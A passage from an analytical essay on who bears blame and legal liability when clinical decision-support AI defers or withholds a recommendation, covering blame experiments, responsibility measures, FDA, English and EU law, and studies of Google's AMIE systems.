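Handing the decision to a person cut A's punishment by about 70%. Handing it to the die cut the punishment by only about 36% from the 4.64 points that A lost in that variation for choosing the unfair split directly. People noticed the advantage, and 56% of A players passed the decision on when punishment was possible, compared with 17% when it was not. In a ten-round version, the punishers never learned to blame A more, and A players passed the decision on increasingly often.

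To explain these results, Bartling and Fischbacher suggest that people blame each player according to how much their action raised the probability of the bad outcome. This idea can be applied roughly to the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, in which clinicians wrongly left 31% of patients untreated with no AI and 42% after a deferral. Taking those figures at face value, the deferral raised the probability of this error by 11 percentage points, and the doctor's decision raised it by another 58, from 42% to certainty. The hospital that installed the software would therefore bear 11/69 of the blame, or about 16%, and the doctor 84%. Under this rule, whoever acts last will usually get the largest share, because the last action settles the outcome.

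The comparison with a hospital is imperfect. Player B profited from the unfair split, so the others were punishing greed, whereas a doctor who misses pneumonia has made an honest mistake. Player A also chose to pass a particular decision on, while a hospital sets a threshold long before the patient arrives. That gap in time could make the hospital's role even harder for a juror to see.

### Sharing blame with a machine

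The result with the die suggests that people find it harder to pass blame to a mechanism than to another person, and research on AI advisers is consistent with this. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) had people divide responsibility between a decision-maker and an adviser on a scale from 0 (all on the decision-maker) to 100 (all on the adviser). When the decision-maker followed advice to be selfish, the average was 37.8 for a human adviser and 35.7 for an AI. The difference is small, and participants did not punish people any less for following a human. In both cases, the decision-maker kept nearly two thirds of the responsibility. If doctors are similar, they already bear most of the blame when they follow a recommendation, and not having one adds some more.

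In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), people read about a team whose work led to a morally bad outcome. They held a human member more responsible when the other member was an AI than when it was another human. The proposed reason is that an AI seems less autonomous than a person, so the human seems to be the one who decided. *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) cites a conflicting experiment, in which perceived responsibility and guilt did not differ significantly between all-human teams and human-machine teams.

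Blame may depend more on how much the AI leaves for others to decide than on the fact that it is an AI. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes a scenario in which one party tells another to make money, and the second independently decides to hack into bank accounts. Participants mostly blamed the hacker, whether it was the human or the AI. A deferral likewise gives the doctor a task, deciding about the pneumonia, and leaves the doctor to choose how to do it.

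### The moral crumple zone

The researcher Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the system and its makers as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside. The person is usually the nearest human, such as a pilot or a driver, and has little control over what the system does. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) describes how designers create this position by keeping a human in the process to handle unexpected events, even when the human may be unable to do so.

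Driving is a hard case because a car can hand control back to the driver at any moment. Tesla's Autopilot steers and adjusts speed, but the driver must supervise it. In June 2022, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration reported on 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot had hit emergency or road-maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot had given up control less than one second before impact.

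A driver can do almost nothing in the last second before impact, so blaming the driver for that second would make them a moral crumple zone. But the driver's duty to watch the road began much earlier. Where video was available, NHTSA found that the scene ahead would have been visible to the driver for an average of eight seconds before impact. An attentive driver could have braked in that time, so some blame is reasonable.

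*How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes a study in which people who trusted a self-driving system more were less likely to stay aware enough to take back control. Respondents generally accepted that they were responsible when using such a vehicle, so accepting responsibility evidently does not keep people ready to act.

The finding about the last second led to suspicion that Tesla could use late disengagements to say that Autopilot was off. Under NHTSA's reporting rules, a late disengagement can't hide a crash, because companies must report certain crashes if the system was in use at any time in the previous 30 seconds. A hospital could likewise record a deferral as part of the software's involvement in a case, so that a review of a missed pneumonia would examine the software as well as the doctor.

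A doctor who gets a deferral usually has more control than those drivers did. The doctor can examine the patient again, order a test or call a colleague, and the patient will probably still be treatable in an hour. The term "moral crumple zone" fits better as that control shrinks. A doctor who has relied on the software all night and has two minutes for a patient it can't assess is much more like those drivers.

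### A measure of human responsibility

Douer and Meyer have proposed a way to calculate how much a person contributes to decisions made with a machine. It measures causal responsibility and doesn't try to settle who deserves blame. The calculation uses entropy, a measure of how unpredictable something is. For a choice X, where p(x) is the probability of each possible action, the entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

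A choice between two equally likely actions has an entropy of 1, and a choice that always goes the same way has an entropy of 0. If Y is the machine's output, H(X | Y) is the average unpredictability that remains in the person's choice once you know that output. When the person makes the final decision, their responsibility is

H(X | Y) ÷ H(X)

This equals 0 if the machine's output completely determines what the person does, and 1 if the person's choices have no connection with it.

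Suppose an AI recommends antibiotics for half of a doctor's patients and no antibiotics for the other half, and the doctor follows nine in ten recommendations of each kind. The doctor treats half the patients overall, so the entropy of the doctor's choice, H(X), is 1. Once you know the recommendation, the choice is a 90–10 split, which has an entropy of 0.47. The doctor's responsibility is therefore 47%.

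Now suppose the AI withholds its recommendation for some or all patients, and the doctor treats the rest as before.

| AI's output | What the doctor does without a recommendation | Doctor's responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends for every patient | – | 47% |
| Silent on one patient in five | Treats half of them | 58% |
| Silent on one patient in five | Treats a fifth of them | 53% |
| Silent on every patient | Treats half of them | 100% |

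The responsibility score rises as the AI makes fewer recommendations, even though the doctor has gained no knowledge or skill. Suppose the recommendations are right for 90% of patients, and the doctor is no better than chance at picking which ones to reject. With recommendations, the doctor is right 82% of the time. If the AI then stops making recommendations and the doctor decides by tossing a coin, accuracy falls to 50% while responsibility rises to 100%. This happens because the score measures how independent the doctor's decisions are of the AI, not the doctor's ability.

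The third row of the table shows that the measure can detect some of the effect of giving no recommendation. A doctor who takes a blank to mean "probably healthy" treats fewer of those patients, which makes the choice more predictable from the machine's output and lowers the doctor's responsibility score from 58% to 53%. The general version of the formula accounts for all the information the machine provides, including predictions. It therefore assigns 0% responsibility to a doctor who always treats patients who score above 50 and never treats the others, even though the machine never recommended a treatment.

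*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested the measure in two laboratory experiments where people classified items with a machine's help. Its predictions correlated strongly with how much people actually contributed and how much they felt they had contributed. The exception was people who were poor at the task and had a much better machine. They relied on the machine less than they should have, and so took on more responsibility than was sensible.

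Douer and Meyer worry mainly about people who are officially in charge of a very capable system but contribute almost nothing to its decisions. They argue that having a human in the loop doesn't by itself make the human's role meaningful. When the system withholds a recommendation, the person does determine the outcome but may lack the information to choose well. Porter and colleagues hold that moral responsibility requires both control and knowledge, and Douer and Meyer's measure covers only control. A hospital that used the measure to show that its doctors had "meaningful" control could therefore improve its figures by switching the software off.

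### What doctors think

Many doctors expect to take the blame even when they follow a recommendation. *Doctors' perception on the ethical use of AI-enabled clinical decision support systems* (Huang, Lim and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with 30 doctors at a large Singapore hospital about a fictional surgeon named Max. Max's patient, a tourist from South India, develops an infection after surgery, and Max prescribes the antibiotic that the AI recommends. The bacterium turns out to be a resistant strain that is common in India but rare in Singapore, where the AI's training data came from.

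Twenty-two of the 30 said liability falls on the final decision-maker, in this case Max. "You can't blame a machine," said one, who also called the situation "not ideal". Others would have spread the blame. One said the hospital was responsible because Max had followed its policy, and another pointed to whoever had introduced the tool and decided how thoroughly to test it.

*Are physicians ready for precision antibiotic prescribing?* (Huang, George and colleagues, 2023) reports earlier interviews with 15 doctors in Singapore and 30 in India, which show the reasoning behind the majority view. Most of the doctors considered themselves liable because they make the final decision, and one explained that clinicians are responsible because they can override the software. Some thought the hospital should take responsibility if it made the tool compulsory.

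A deferral changes little for doctors who never believed that a recommendation protected them. These doctors may be too pessimistic, since Tobia and colleagues found that potential jurors judge doctors less harshly when they follow an AI's recommendation. However, doctors can judge public opinion well in some settings. In Pezzo and Pezzo's study, medical students were less harsh than undergraduates but accurately predicted how harsh the undergraduates would be.

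A deferral matters more to the minority who would have excused Max. They argued mainly that he had trusted a tool his hospital had approved and followed its recommendation. He could not have used that defence if the tool had deferred to him, although he could still have argued that the hospital had chosen a tool with too little data on patients like his. The interviewers asked only about a doctor who followed a recommendation, so it isn't clear how many of these doctors would have accepted that argument.

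### A missing experiment

None of these experiments included an AI that took part in the case and declined to advise, so the effect of a deferral on blame is hard to predict from them. Jurors might see a deferral as an excuse, because it suggests that the case was difficult. The brain bleed results support this, since jurors were much more lenient when they knew that a highly reliable AI had made the same mistake. Jurors might instead see the deferral as a warning that should have made the doctor more careful. The experiment by Bartling and Fischbacher suggests that they would at least see the decision as entirely the doctor's.

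A direct test could use the case of the patient with untreated pneumonia. Every juror would read about the same symptoms, the same decision not to give antibiotics and the same death. In the first three versions, the hospital has no AI, the AI wrongly agrees that the patient doesn't need antibiotics, or the AI recommends antibiotics and the doctor refuses. The new versions would have the AI defer to the doctor, show evidence without a recommendation, or leave the recommendation blank without explanation. Comparing the deferral version with the no-AI version would show whether jurors blame the doctor more when the doctor is named as the decision-maker.

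Each group would need about 370 people, more than in the radiology study, to give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 56% to 66% in the share of jurors siding with the patient. Jurors should also rate the doctor, the hospital and the developer separately. If they divided responsibility between the three on a single scale, less blame for one would mean more for another, so the experiment could not show whether a deferral makes all three look less responsible.

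The experiment should also vary how much time the doctor had. If jurors blamed a doctor with two minutes as much as one with an hour, that would be good evidence of a moral crumple zone. Some jurors could also learn that the hospital had set the threshold so high that this doctor received forty deferrals in one shift. If they didn't blame the hospital more than the other jurors did, hospitals would have little reason to fear a jury when they choose a threshold.

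## How the law treats a missing recommendation

A jury judges a doctor after a patient has been harmed, but other legal rules matter much earlier, when a company is deciding what its software will show. If offering a recommendation requires a regulator's approval or risks a fine, the company has a reason to withhold it, whether or not withholding it helps the person making the decision.

### The FDA's four tests

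The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if it is meant to help diagnose or treat disease, and many devices need the agency's permission before they can be sold. In 2016 Congress exempted decision-support software for health professionals if it passes four tests. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these tests. The last column of the table applies them to the software that scores breathless patients for pneumonia.

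| Test | What the software must do | The pneumonia software |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Not analyse medical images or continuous signals, such as a heart trace | Fails, because it reads chest X-rays |
| Information | Display or analyse ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, test results and guidelines | Passes for laboratory results and vital signs |
| Recommendation | Support or offer recommendations to a health professional without directing their judgement | Doubtful, because each score points to one diagnosis |
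| Review | Let the professional check the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't mainly rely on it | Probably fails, because the decision is urgent |

Software has to pass all four, so the pneumonia software is a device because of the X-rays alone. Hiding a score or replacing every score with evidence would not change that. A developer can gain from withholding a recommendation only if the software uses simpler information, such as symptoms or a radiologist's written report.

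The exemption depends on the doctor checking each recommendation, because nobody at the FDA checks exempt software before it goes on sale. The agency thinks this check can't work for urgent decisions, because the doctor is unlikely to have time and automation bias gets worse under pressure.

### Lists and single answers

In its 2022 guidance, the FDA said that software was a device if it gave "a single, specific, selected output or solution" instead of a list of options or complete information. The lawyers Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) quote this passage in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, along with another that treated a risk score for a particular disease the same way. Software that gave such a score without a recommendation was therefore still a device, although the guidance favoured software that gave lists or only evidence.

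The FDA dropped both passages in January 2026. Software that gives a single answer still fails the recommendation test, but the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software passes the other tests. One of the FDA's examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. The table assumes that the software passes the other tests unless otherwise noted.

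| What the software does | 2022 guidance | January 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Names one antibiotic, the only appropriate choice | Device | Fails the test, but no enforcement |
| Names one antibiotic when others are also appropriate | Device | Device |
| Lists the appropriate antibiotics | Exempt | Exempt |
| Names one antibiotic, using spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection | Device | Device |

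The new policy resembles Chow's rule in that software can name one answer when the case is clear but has to offer options when it is doubtful. The old policy gave developers a reason to list several options even when only one made sense.

Someone still has to decide which cases are clear enough for a single answer. Arnold & Porter's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" on Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearable Products* (2026), a law firm's advisory, points out that the FDA has not defined "clinically appropriate". For diagnoses, the agency accepts a single answer when the alternatives are "highly improbable". If a developer took that to mean a probability below 5%, the software would show both pneumonia and heart failure for a patient with a 6% chance of heart failure, but only pneumonia for a patient with a 4% chance. The doctor might never learn that the developer had chosen this cutoff.

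The best argument for preferring lists is that they make doctors compare options. In the experiment by Benk and Miller, people who saw a recommendation accepted less evidence as sufficient, and a list might prevent that. But a developer could meet the requirement by adding an antibiotic that no sensible doctor would choose. The FDA also accepts ranked lists, and the top item on a ranked list is close to a recommendation. In both cases, the developer avoids regulation, and the doctor gets much the same advice along with formal responsibility for choosing.

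The 2026 policy removes the reason to pad a list, but it lets more single answers reach doctors without review. It is also less secure than an exemption because the agency can reverse it. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, another law firm's summary, describes software with a single recommendation as potentially "non-device". Gonzalez and Newberger's reading, that the software remains a device the agency has chosen not to regulate, is closer to the text.

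Neither approach deals properly with abstention. The FDA recommends that software tell doctors about missing, corrupted or unexpected data, so a note that the X-ray was blurred would fit its advice much better than "the model defers to you". But the review test is about the basis for a recommendation, and when the software makes no recommendation, the doctor has none to review. The exemption also covers only software for professionals. The FDA treats software that gives recommendations to patients as a device, even if it offers them a list.

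### Negligence after an abstention

In England, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would accept what they did as proper and that opinion stands up to logical analysis. Lawyers call these requirements the Bolam and Bolitho tests, after the cases that established them.

On 7 July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group that clarifies how English law applies to new technology, published a statement on harm caused by AI. A senior judge chairs the group (Fountain Court, *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026). The statement is non-binding guidance (Stevens & Bolton, *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026). The Taskforce considers reasonable care to be "profession-specific, task-specific, and situation-specific" (Clyde & Co, *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms*, 2026). Clyde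 & Co expects the Bolam test to remain central.

A deferral doesn't lower this standard. The doctor with the breathless patient has to consider pneumonia as carefully as a doctor without the software would. The message could make a poor decision harder to defend. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, said in September 2026 that such cases may depend on whether a clinician disregarded a known limitation of the AI. "The model defers to you" is a plain notice of a limitation. If the hospital had taught its staff that the message is not evidence either way, a doctor who wrote "AI negative for pneumonia" in the notes would struggle to give a logical reason for that entry.

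The doctor also loses a possible defence. If an AI gives a wrong answer and the doctor reasonably relied on it, Clyde & Co expect the defendant to argue that there was no negligence. If that argument succeeds, the patient's claim fails. After a deferral, the doctor has to defend their own reasoning, which is worse for the doctor but arguably better for the patient, who can at least ask a court to examine a person's decision. But the doctor also has no recommendation to go against, which matters if, as *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports, doctors who disagree with AI are more likely to lose malpractice suits.

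The patient or their family must also show that the negligence caused the harm. Suppose prompt antibiotics would have saved 60 of every 100 patients who would otherwise die in this condition. The family can then show that treatment would probably have saved this patient. If antibiotics would have saved only 40, the family usually can't, and English courts don't award 40% of the damages instead. Courts can sometimes accept that negligence made a "material contribution" to the harm, and the Taskforce sees no reason in principle not to apply this approach to AI.

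English law can also penalise too much withholding. The Taskforce gives the example of a radiologist who might be negligent for not using an AI that is good at finding tumours. Bhatt and Sargeant suggest that a hospital might hide accurate predictions from its senior doctors. The hospital would need a logical reason for doing so.

### Who pays

The doctor often won't have to pay damages. An NHS trust, the body that runs a hospital, is responsible for its employees' negligence and also owes patients a duty of its own, which it can't delegate. Clyde & Co say this means a trust is unlikely to escape liability by blaming a defective tool. NHS Resolution's schemes cover negligence claims over NHS care, even when staff have used AI in ways their employer had not approved. NHS Resolution considers claims against NHS organisations far more likely than claims against developers. The trust is therefore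 the main "liability sink", although the doctor may still have to answer to a regulator.

A trust that pays compensation to a patient can try to recover the money from the developer, either through their contract or under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, which lets parties liable for the same damage share liability. The trust's position is weaker if the software deferred, because the trust can't point to a wrong answer. It would do better to negotiate terms in advance on how often the software may defer and what the developer must disclose about those cases.

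In the United States, the American Medical Association (AMA) has proposed dividing responsibility between doctors, developers and health systems. Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the AMA's framework also targets the contract terms that decide whether a software vendor or its customer covers a claim. In *Docs want legal shield from AI errors*, Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report that the association called in November 2026 for laws to protect doctors when AI products injure patients. Such a law might do little for a doctor whose AI declined to make a recommendation, because it would be hard to show that a product that gave no answer had injured anyone.

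Much of this is still prediction. NHS Resolution said in September 2026 that relevant case law had not yet clarified the standard of care for AI tools. Its *Equipment malfunction, Problems with Medical Records, or Lack of Facilities (FOI_7730)* sets out a request for the number of claims in which technology, software or AI was a primary cause, but gives no totals, so it can't show how many such claims patients in England have brought, if any.

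### The developer's silence

Negligence law generally treats failing to help someone more leniently than making them worse off. A passer-by who ignores a stranger's cry for help usually commits no legal wrong, but a doctor who has accepted a patient can be negligent for doing nothing. The developer of the pneumonia software has never met the patient, so it would probably describe a missing score as a mere failure to help.

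A case about an icy road shows how an English court might approach that argument. In 2014, police officers went to the scene of a crash on black ice, put up a warning sign, and took it away when they left. Malcolm Tindall then died in another crash on the same stretch of road. In *Tindall v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (2024), the UK Supreme Court held that the police were not liable, because they had not made the road more dangerous than it was before they came. The court accepted that someone can be liable for putting another person off helping, but the argument failed in this case because nothing showed that the police knew, or should have known, that the driver in the first crash had been warning other motorists.

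The developer can argue that the patient was no worse off than in a hospital without the software. But the developer knows that a doctor is there to help, and the lack of a recommendation may mislead the doctor into not treating the patient. Jabbour and colleagues found a rise in wrongly untreated patients, from 31% to 42%. If deferral caused that rise, the software did make patients worse off, and choosing when it defers was an act like any other design decision.

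A patient could still lose on the same figures. Of every 42 patients wrongly left untreated after a deferral, about 31 would have gone untreated anyway. The chance that the deferral made the difference for any one of them is therefore about 11 in 42, or 26%, well short of the "more likely than not" standard that a court requires. The deferral would have to more than double the rate of patients wrongly left untreated, to above 62%, before these figures alone could prove an individual's case. A developer's choice could therefore harm many patients, none of whom could prove it.

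A patient might instead argue that the developer should have shown the hidden score, but they would need to know what it was. If the software had scored pneumonia at 20, showing the score would have made the doctor even less likely to give antibiotics. Most of the scores withheld in the experiment were wrong, so this argument would often fail.

A claim for failure to warn looks stronger. In American law, a manufacturer can be liable for not warning about a foreseeable danger, and for prescription drugs and many medical devices the warning usually goes to the doctor. In the tests by Pesenti and colleagues, a deferred scan was about four or five times as likely as an average one to show a collapsed lung. A developer who knew this and told radiologists only that the model had deferred would be withholding a fact they needed. The developer could reply that the deferral was itself a warning, but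 it warns the radiologist only against relying on the software and doesn't tell them that the patient is more likely than average to have a collapsed lung.

Product liability is also possible, but it is uncertain how it applies to software in England. Clyde & Co say that a chatbot might not count as a product under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, while radiology equipment with built-in AI might. The Law Commission, which reviews the law for the government, plans to consider whether the Act's definition of a product should change.

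### When a score counts as a decision

European data protection law gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect them. A company might try to avoid this rule by producing a score and leaving the decision to someone else. The EU's Court of Justice limited that option in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency.

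After a lender refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA about the data behind her credit score. SCHUFA told her the score and broadly how it calculated scores, but would not disclose how much weight it gave each factor. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant would have nobody to ask about the reasoning, because the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had reached the score.

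This is the clearest example of a legal rule based on how people use an output, even if the output contains no recommendation. SCHUFA never told a lender to reject anyone, but that did not protect it. The rule's weakness is that it depends on lenders' behaviour, which the company producing the score may not be able to see. The same score could count as a decision at a bank that follows it automatically but not at one where staff examine each application.

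The judgment concerned a score that existed. If software declined to score an applicant, and a lender refused everyone without a score, the missing score would determine the result as surely as an actual one. The court's reasoning could plausibly extend to that case, though the developer would argue that it had decided nothing.

### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, which include most medical AI (Iong, 2026, *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*). Developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, interpret their output correctly, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop them. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

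The Act originally required the duties to start on 2 August 2026 for uses such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. Amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 would delay these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest.

The duties offer real protection if regulators apply them to missing recommendations as well as to the recommendations the software makes. The developer would then have to tell the hospital which kinds of patient the software defers on, because a doctor can't interpret a missing recommendation correctly without knowing this. A doctor handling forty deferrals in a shift could also argue that the hospital had not given them the support that oversight requires. On a narrower reading, the Act lets a developer supply a manual and an override button, and leaves the hospital to find someone capable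 of using them. Training may not be enough, since *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) cites a trial in which wrong advice misled doctors who had been trained in AI literacy.

The Act also gives some developers a reason to withhold recommendations. In areas such as hiring, a system can avoid the high-risk category if it does only preparatory work and doesn't materially influence the decision. A tool that organises job applications might qualify for this exemption, but one that recommends candidates would not. A system that profiles individuals remains high-risk whether or not it recommends anything.

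### The new Product Liability Directive

A new EU directive makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defective products, including software, without proof of negligence. It applies to products that enter the market from 9 December 2026. The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to make it easier for people to claim compensation, but later withdrew it.

A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect. Courts consider how the manufacturer presented it and how people could foreseeably use it. If the purpose of a product is to prevent harm, they also consider whether it did so. An alert system sold to catch missed cancers could therefore be defective because it failed to flag an obvious tumour.

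Deferral is a harder case. A developer who says openly that the software will not assess one patient in five can argue that nobody was entitled to expect an answer for every patient. A patient can reply that doctors will foreseeably take a blank to mean "no", and that software that makes this mistake likely is unsafe even if it works exactly as the manual describes.

Other parts of the directive make it harder for a developer to avoid liability by blaming the doctor. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence, which could include how it chose the threshold for deferring, and can presume a defect if the developer refuses. If a defect and a doctor's mistake together cause harm, the mistake does not reduce what the developer owes the patient. Telling the doctor that "the model defers to you" may affect what a patient can expect of the software, but it can't transfer the developer's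 liability to the doctor.

### Bans on professional advice from chatbots

Some laws require an AI to withhold advice. In August 2025 Illinois banned companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Professionals may use AI for administrative work and to draft treatment recommendations, but they must review and approve those recommendations. The AI may not make therapeutic decisions on its own or communicate with clients as a therapist would.

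A New York proposal, Senate Bill S7263, covers more professions. It would make a chatbot's owner liable for damage caused by substantive advice that only a licensed person, such as a doctor or lawyer, may give. The owner could not avoid liability just by telling users they were talking to a machine. By contrast, in the Tesla verdict that Bhatt and Sargeant describe, a notice to drivers helped the company.

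The best argument for these laws is accountability in Bovens's sense. A licensing board can question a therapist and revoke their licence, but a chatbot answers to nobody. If only licensed people give advice, a client who is harmed can complain to the board. The laws may also protect clients who may be too distressed to recognise bad advice from a chatbot that sounds confident.

The case against both laws is that they penalise mistakes in giving advice but not in withholding it, even when someone comes to harm as a result. Suppose a reply has a one in a thousand chance of leading to a $10,000 fine. The expected cost is $10, far more than a company is likely to earn from a single reply. The company would save money by refusing, even if the advice would help nearly everyone who received it. The harm would fall on people with no one else to ask.

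Illinois law allows an AI's recommendation to reach the client only through a professional who has checked it, as in Google's g-AMIE. This keeps a person answerable and still lets the client get the advice, but it does not help people who turned to a chatbot because they could not get an appointment.

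## Ways of dividing judgment between people and AI

One of several ways to divide a decision between people and software is to send the AI's recommendation through a professional, as Illinois requires and g-AMIE does. The options differ in who sees the AI's conclusion, when they see it, and who has to justify the result.

| Arrangement | Who sees the AI's conclusion | When | Who must justify the result |
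|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommends to the doctor | Doctor | Before deciding | Doctor |
| Doctor answers first (cognitive forcing) | Doctor | After a first answer | Doctor |
| AI interviews the patient and drafts a plan (g-AMIE) | Doctor, then patient | After the interview | Doctor who signs the draft |
| AI suggests possible diagnoses to the patient | Patient, then doctor | Before the appointment | Doctor who treats the patient |
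| AI decides some cases and a person decides the rest unaided | Nobody, in the person's cases | Never | The person for their own cases; unclear for the AI's |

In most rows, an individual professional has to justify the result, no matter how much of the thinking they did. That changes only when the AI decides some cases alone, because no doctor has looked at those cases.

### A doctor who signs the AI's draft

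Vedadi and colleagues tested g-AMIE in 60 simulated consultations in which actors typed the patients' answers. The actors repeated each scenario with a group of 20 early-career primary care physicians and a group of 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Both groups also had to avoid individual advice. More experienced physicians then reviewed every note and draft message without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it. Independent physicians rated the notes before and after this review.

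| Result | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoided individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewer accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Reviewer's edits did not improve the diagnosis | 93.3% | 83.3% | 80.0% |

g-AMIE mostly succeeded in withholding advice from the patient. When an actor asked whether the problem could be cancer, it acknowledged the worry and declined to discuss specific possibilities. Even in the other 10% of scenarios, the rater did not find that it had "definitely" given advice. But only one person rated each conversation, and it is hard to judge what counts as advice. When three people labelled an earlier set of dialogues, they agreed on 80% of the turns. The physicians' low score is weak evidence about their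 ability, since they had no training in the task and normally tell patients what they think.

Doctors spent about 40% less time reviewing g-AMIE's work than doctors in an earlier study spent on a full text consultation. The saving is approximate because the two studies used different doctors. Reviewers also said that reading and editing the long notes was hard work.

The most troubling result is that the edits worsened the diagnosis more often than they improved it. In g-AMIE's 60 scenarios, they worsened it in 13, improved it in 4 and left its quality unchanged in 43. If edits that changed the quality were as likely to help as to harm, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in twenty.

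There are some innocent explanations. The AI's list of diagnoses included the right one in 92% of scenarios, so an edit had more room to lower the quality than to raise it. The reviewers were new to the task and couldn't question the patient themselves. They also did useful things that wouldn't show up in a rating of the diagnosis, such as advising more urgent care and correcting details the AI had got wrong, which can affect the diagnosis. In one case, g-AMIE overlooked a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so considered an inflamed gallbladder less likely. However, the independent raters thought reviewers had failed to edit the message to the patient appropriately in 26 of the 60 scenarios.

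A doctor's accountability in this arrangement has to rest on being able to explain why they signed and being able to refuse, because they usually won't have improved the diagnosis. They can explain their decision, since they have the full transcript and can check whether the draft follows from what the patient said. Their power to refuse is weaker. Reviewers rejected four of g-AMIE's messages, and their only alternative was to request a follow-up consultation.

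Both of these also depend on the doctor reading the draft. A doctor who has signed forty good drafts in a row may skim the next one, and the signature will look the same. That doctor is close to being a moral crumple zone, responsible on paper for a decision they had little part in making. A better test would be to plant serious errors in some drafts and count how many the reviewers caught. If they caught most of them, their signatures would be evidence of real review, even if their other edits did no good.

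### Telling the patient first

Google has also tried nearly the opposite arrangement with real patients. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports on 100 adults who chatted with AMIE, the system behind g-AMIE, up to five days before an urgent care appointment in Boston. AMIE told them about possible diagnoses to discuss with their doctor, who received the transcript, a summary and the list of diagnoses before the visit.

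A second doctor watched each chat live and could stop it if, for example, the patient was in distress or the AI said something that could cause harm. Afterwards, this supervisor corrected any mistakes with the patient. No supervisor stopped any of the 100 chats, which is still compatible with a true stopping rate of up to about 3%. The clinic had screened out emergencies, pregnant patients and mental health complaints.

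AMIE's list included the eventual diagnosis in 90% of cases. Raters who didn't know the source judged its diagnoses and plans about as good overall as the doctors', but found the doctors' plans more practical and cost-effective. The doctors could read AMIE's list first, so their diagnoses weren't fully independent of it.

Responsibilities are clearer here than with g-AMIE. The supervisor is responsible for the safety of the conversation, and the treating doctor, who can examine the patient and ask new questions, is responsible for the diagnosis. The patient gets an early opinion and can raise it at the visit. But one doctor has to watch the chat and another has to see the patient, so the arrangement saves little or no medical time. A hospital that dropped the live supervisor to save money would lose the person who corrects the AI's mistakes before the patient goes home believing them.

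The clinic study had no comparison group. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* announces a larger trial with the American healthcare provider Included Health, which could supply one. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AI co-clinician beats GPT-5.4 in blind doctor tests* describes a newer Google system that helps patients while doctors keep clinical authority. In simulations, experienced doctors were better than the system at identifying critical warning signs.

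### Giving each X-ray to the AI or the radiologist

In these two arrangements, the AI and the doctor both work on every patient. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) argues that in radiology it is usually better to give a case to only one of them.

In one experiment, 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays under four conditions: with or without an AI's probabilities, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The researchers measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet showing them its probabilities did not improve their assessments on average. The probabilities improved assessments when the AI was confident but worsened them when it was uncertain. The clinical history, which the AI didn't have, did help the radiologists.

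This is odd, because extra information shouldn't hurt someone who uses it correctly. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the problem to two mistakes by the radiologists, who gave the AI too little weight and treated its output as independent of their own reading, although both were based on the same X-ray.

Suppose that 10% of patients have a certain condition, and a hazy patch on the X-ray raises the radiologist's estimate to 40%. The AI has detected the same patch, and its output also implies 40%. It has added nothing, so the estimate should stay where it is. But moving from 10% to 40% multiplies the odds by six, and a radiologist who treats the AI as a second witness will count this evidence again. With the weights estimated from the experiment, 0.88 for the radiologist's own view and 0.26 for the AI's evidence, the new log-odds are

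0.88 × log(0.4 ÷ 0.6) + 0.26 × log 6 = 0.11

which is a probability of about 53%. At full weight, the same mistake would have taken the estimate to 80%. The example also shows why uncertain scores can mislead. When a condition is rare, a score of 40% is far above the usual rate, so it pushes the radiologist upwards even when it contains nothing new.

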